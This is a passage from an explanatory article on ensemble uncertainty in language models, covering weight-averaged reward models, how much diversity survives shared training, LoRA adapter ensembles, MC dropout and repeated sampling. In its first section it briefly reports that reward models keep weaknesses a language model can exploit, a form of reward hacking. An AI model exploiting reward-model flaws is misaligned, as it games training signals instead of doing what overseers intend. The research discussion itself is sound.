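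If the fine-tuned models' weights are close together, the averaged model's score is roughly the mean of their scores, so errors specific to one run should shrink. But the averaged model gives only one score, so developers can't penalise answers on which the members disagree. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this loss may be small.

More seriously, the method depends on shared pretraining, as *WARM* explains, so it can't combine separately pretrained reward models, which made the better ensembles in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Roger Montti, writing in Search Engine Journal, quotes the researchers' caution that the method does not remove all the spurious correlations and biases in the preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly judges that both approaches improve robustness under distribution shift but leave weaknesses that a language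 model can exploit.

### How much diversity survives shared training

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) provides the most direct measurements for language models, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. It compares a model at the end of training with a copy that was made partway through and trained on the remaining data in a different order. For reference, it also includes pairs trained with separate initial weights and data orders.

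The spread, a measure of diversity, is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. It is close to the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) when the members make similar predictions. The table gives the spread as a percentage of the spread between fully separate models, for five model sizes from about 3 million to 170 million weights.

| Share of training in common | Spread retained |
|---|---|
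| 0.5% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

If b is the amount of training before the split and T the total, the lost share of the spread is approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Splitting halfway through training would therefore lose about 63% of the spread and save only a quarter of the compute needed to train two models. The formula can't be right for a split at the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% when the two models would be identical and have no spread. Each result also comes from one original model per size, and the models were tiny by current standards.

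The researchers then tried to recover the lost diversity by rewarding the copy for disagreeing with the original. The strongest reward increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also raised the members' average loss, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' experiments on large image classifiers, where rewarding diversity usually failed to improve accuracy.

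### Ensembles of small adapters

Fine-tuning a whole language model several times requires storing several complete sets of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and training small matrices that it adds to them. A layer with the weight matrix W then uses

W + BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million weights, while B and A together have only 16,000 at rank 8. Five of these adapters add 8% to the layer's storage.

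There are several ways to build an ensemble from adapters:

- Train several adapters separately and average their predictions.
- Train one adapter with dropout on its inputs, then keep the dropout on at prediction time.
- Fit a SWAG Gaussian to one adapter's weights late in training and sample adapters from it.

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) cites work on both separate adapters and SWAG. Adapters largely remove SWAG's storage problem, because the 22 vectors that SWAG keeps would take 22 million numbers for the full layer above but only 352,000 for the adapter. However, doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged, so some of the variation in the adapter's weights may have no effect on predictions.

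Dropout in the adapter has a more basic limitation. The frozen part Wx is the same on every pass, so within one layer only the adapter's contribution varies. For output i, the variance is

q/(1 − q) × Σⱼ (BA)ᵢⱼ² xⱼ²

where q is the dropout rate and xⱼ are the layer's inputs. If the adapter has learned almost nothing, the variance is close to zero for every input, including those about which the pretrained model knows very little. The spread measures how much the output depends on individual parts of the adapter's correction, which may have little to do with gaps in the pretrained model's knowledge.

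Separate adapters also gave little diversity in the November 2026 experiments. The researchers froze the small language models after 62.5% of their training and trained two adapters on the remaining data. The pairs had 9% to 18% of the spread between fully separate models, less than half the spread from continuing to train all the weights. Raising the adapter rank improved each member but did not consistently increase the spread. At every size and rank, the two adapters together predicted worse than one model that had continued training with all its weights.

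These adapters continued the original pretraining task, whereas most users train adapters for a new task with far less data, where separate runs may differ more. The optimiser settings also differed between the adapters and the full models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* notes that Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reported favourable diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. Mühlematter and colleagues compared the LoRA ensembles with other members fine-tuned from a shared model, not with separately pretrained networks. Both results can be right, since adapters could represent most of the uncertainty from fine-tuning but miss most of the uncertainty from pretraining.

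### Dropout in large language models

Dropout is most useful when a network trains on the same examples many times and could overfit them. Pretraining often uses so much text that examples rarely repeat, and developers often omit dropout. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, ended their pretraining runs before completing one pass through the text. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the same researchers used a dropout rate of 0.05 when training their reward models on summaries and chat replies.

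The Bayesian derivation of MC dropout doesn't apply to a model trained without dropout, because the derivation interprets the training loss under random masks. Adding masks to such a model at prediction time measures how sensitive it is to losing some of its units. This sensitivity may be higher on unfamiliar text, but it may also be high wherever a correct prediction depends on a few large activations.

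A user can check whether dropout masks damage the model by comparing its average loss on familiar text with and without them. If the masks clearly raise the loss, at least part of the spread in predictions comes from that damage. A small increase doesn't prove that the spread is informative.

When the model generates text, each dropout member should keep the same mask for the whole answer, because the words in an answer depend on one another. For example, one mask might make the model favour "Marie Curie" and another "Lise Meitner". If the mask changed at every word, the model could write "Marie" under the first mask and then choose the next word under the second.

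### Different models and repeated answers

Users can also ask one language model the same question several times. Most models choose each word at random according to their predicted probabilities, so the answers can differ even though the weights stay the same. If a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, two of its answers will conflict half the time. This variation reflects the spread of one model's prediction, which corresponds to the average member entropy in the JSD formula. The answers don't vary if the user always takes the model's most probable word, however uncertain its prediction is.

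Different models can still give similar answers. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compares interpretations of a psychotherapy case by sixteen language models from ten families. It uses the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers, which would be 1 if all the answers were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common. The sixteen models scored 1.69, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from one model. Much of the variety in such a panel could therefore come from random sampling rather than from differences between the models. Model size and family only partly explained which models differed.

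The task had no single correct answer, so the result doesn't show whether the differences would help to detect errors. To separate sampling noise from differences between the models, a user can collect several answers from each model and compare the variation within models with the variation between them. If the models use the same vocabulary and their probabilities are available, the user can avoid sampling noise by comparing the probabilities on the same text.

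*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* gives some evidence that differences between models justify the extra computation. For several families of public language models, the researchers estimated how much each model still had to learn about a passage by comparing its predictions with those of a reference model, usually a larger one. Among the larger models, the spread between ensemble members ranked passages by this estimate better than the entropy of one model's predictions did. The estimate depends on the reference model, which also makes errors.
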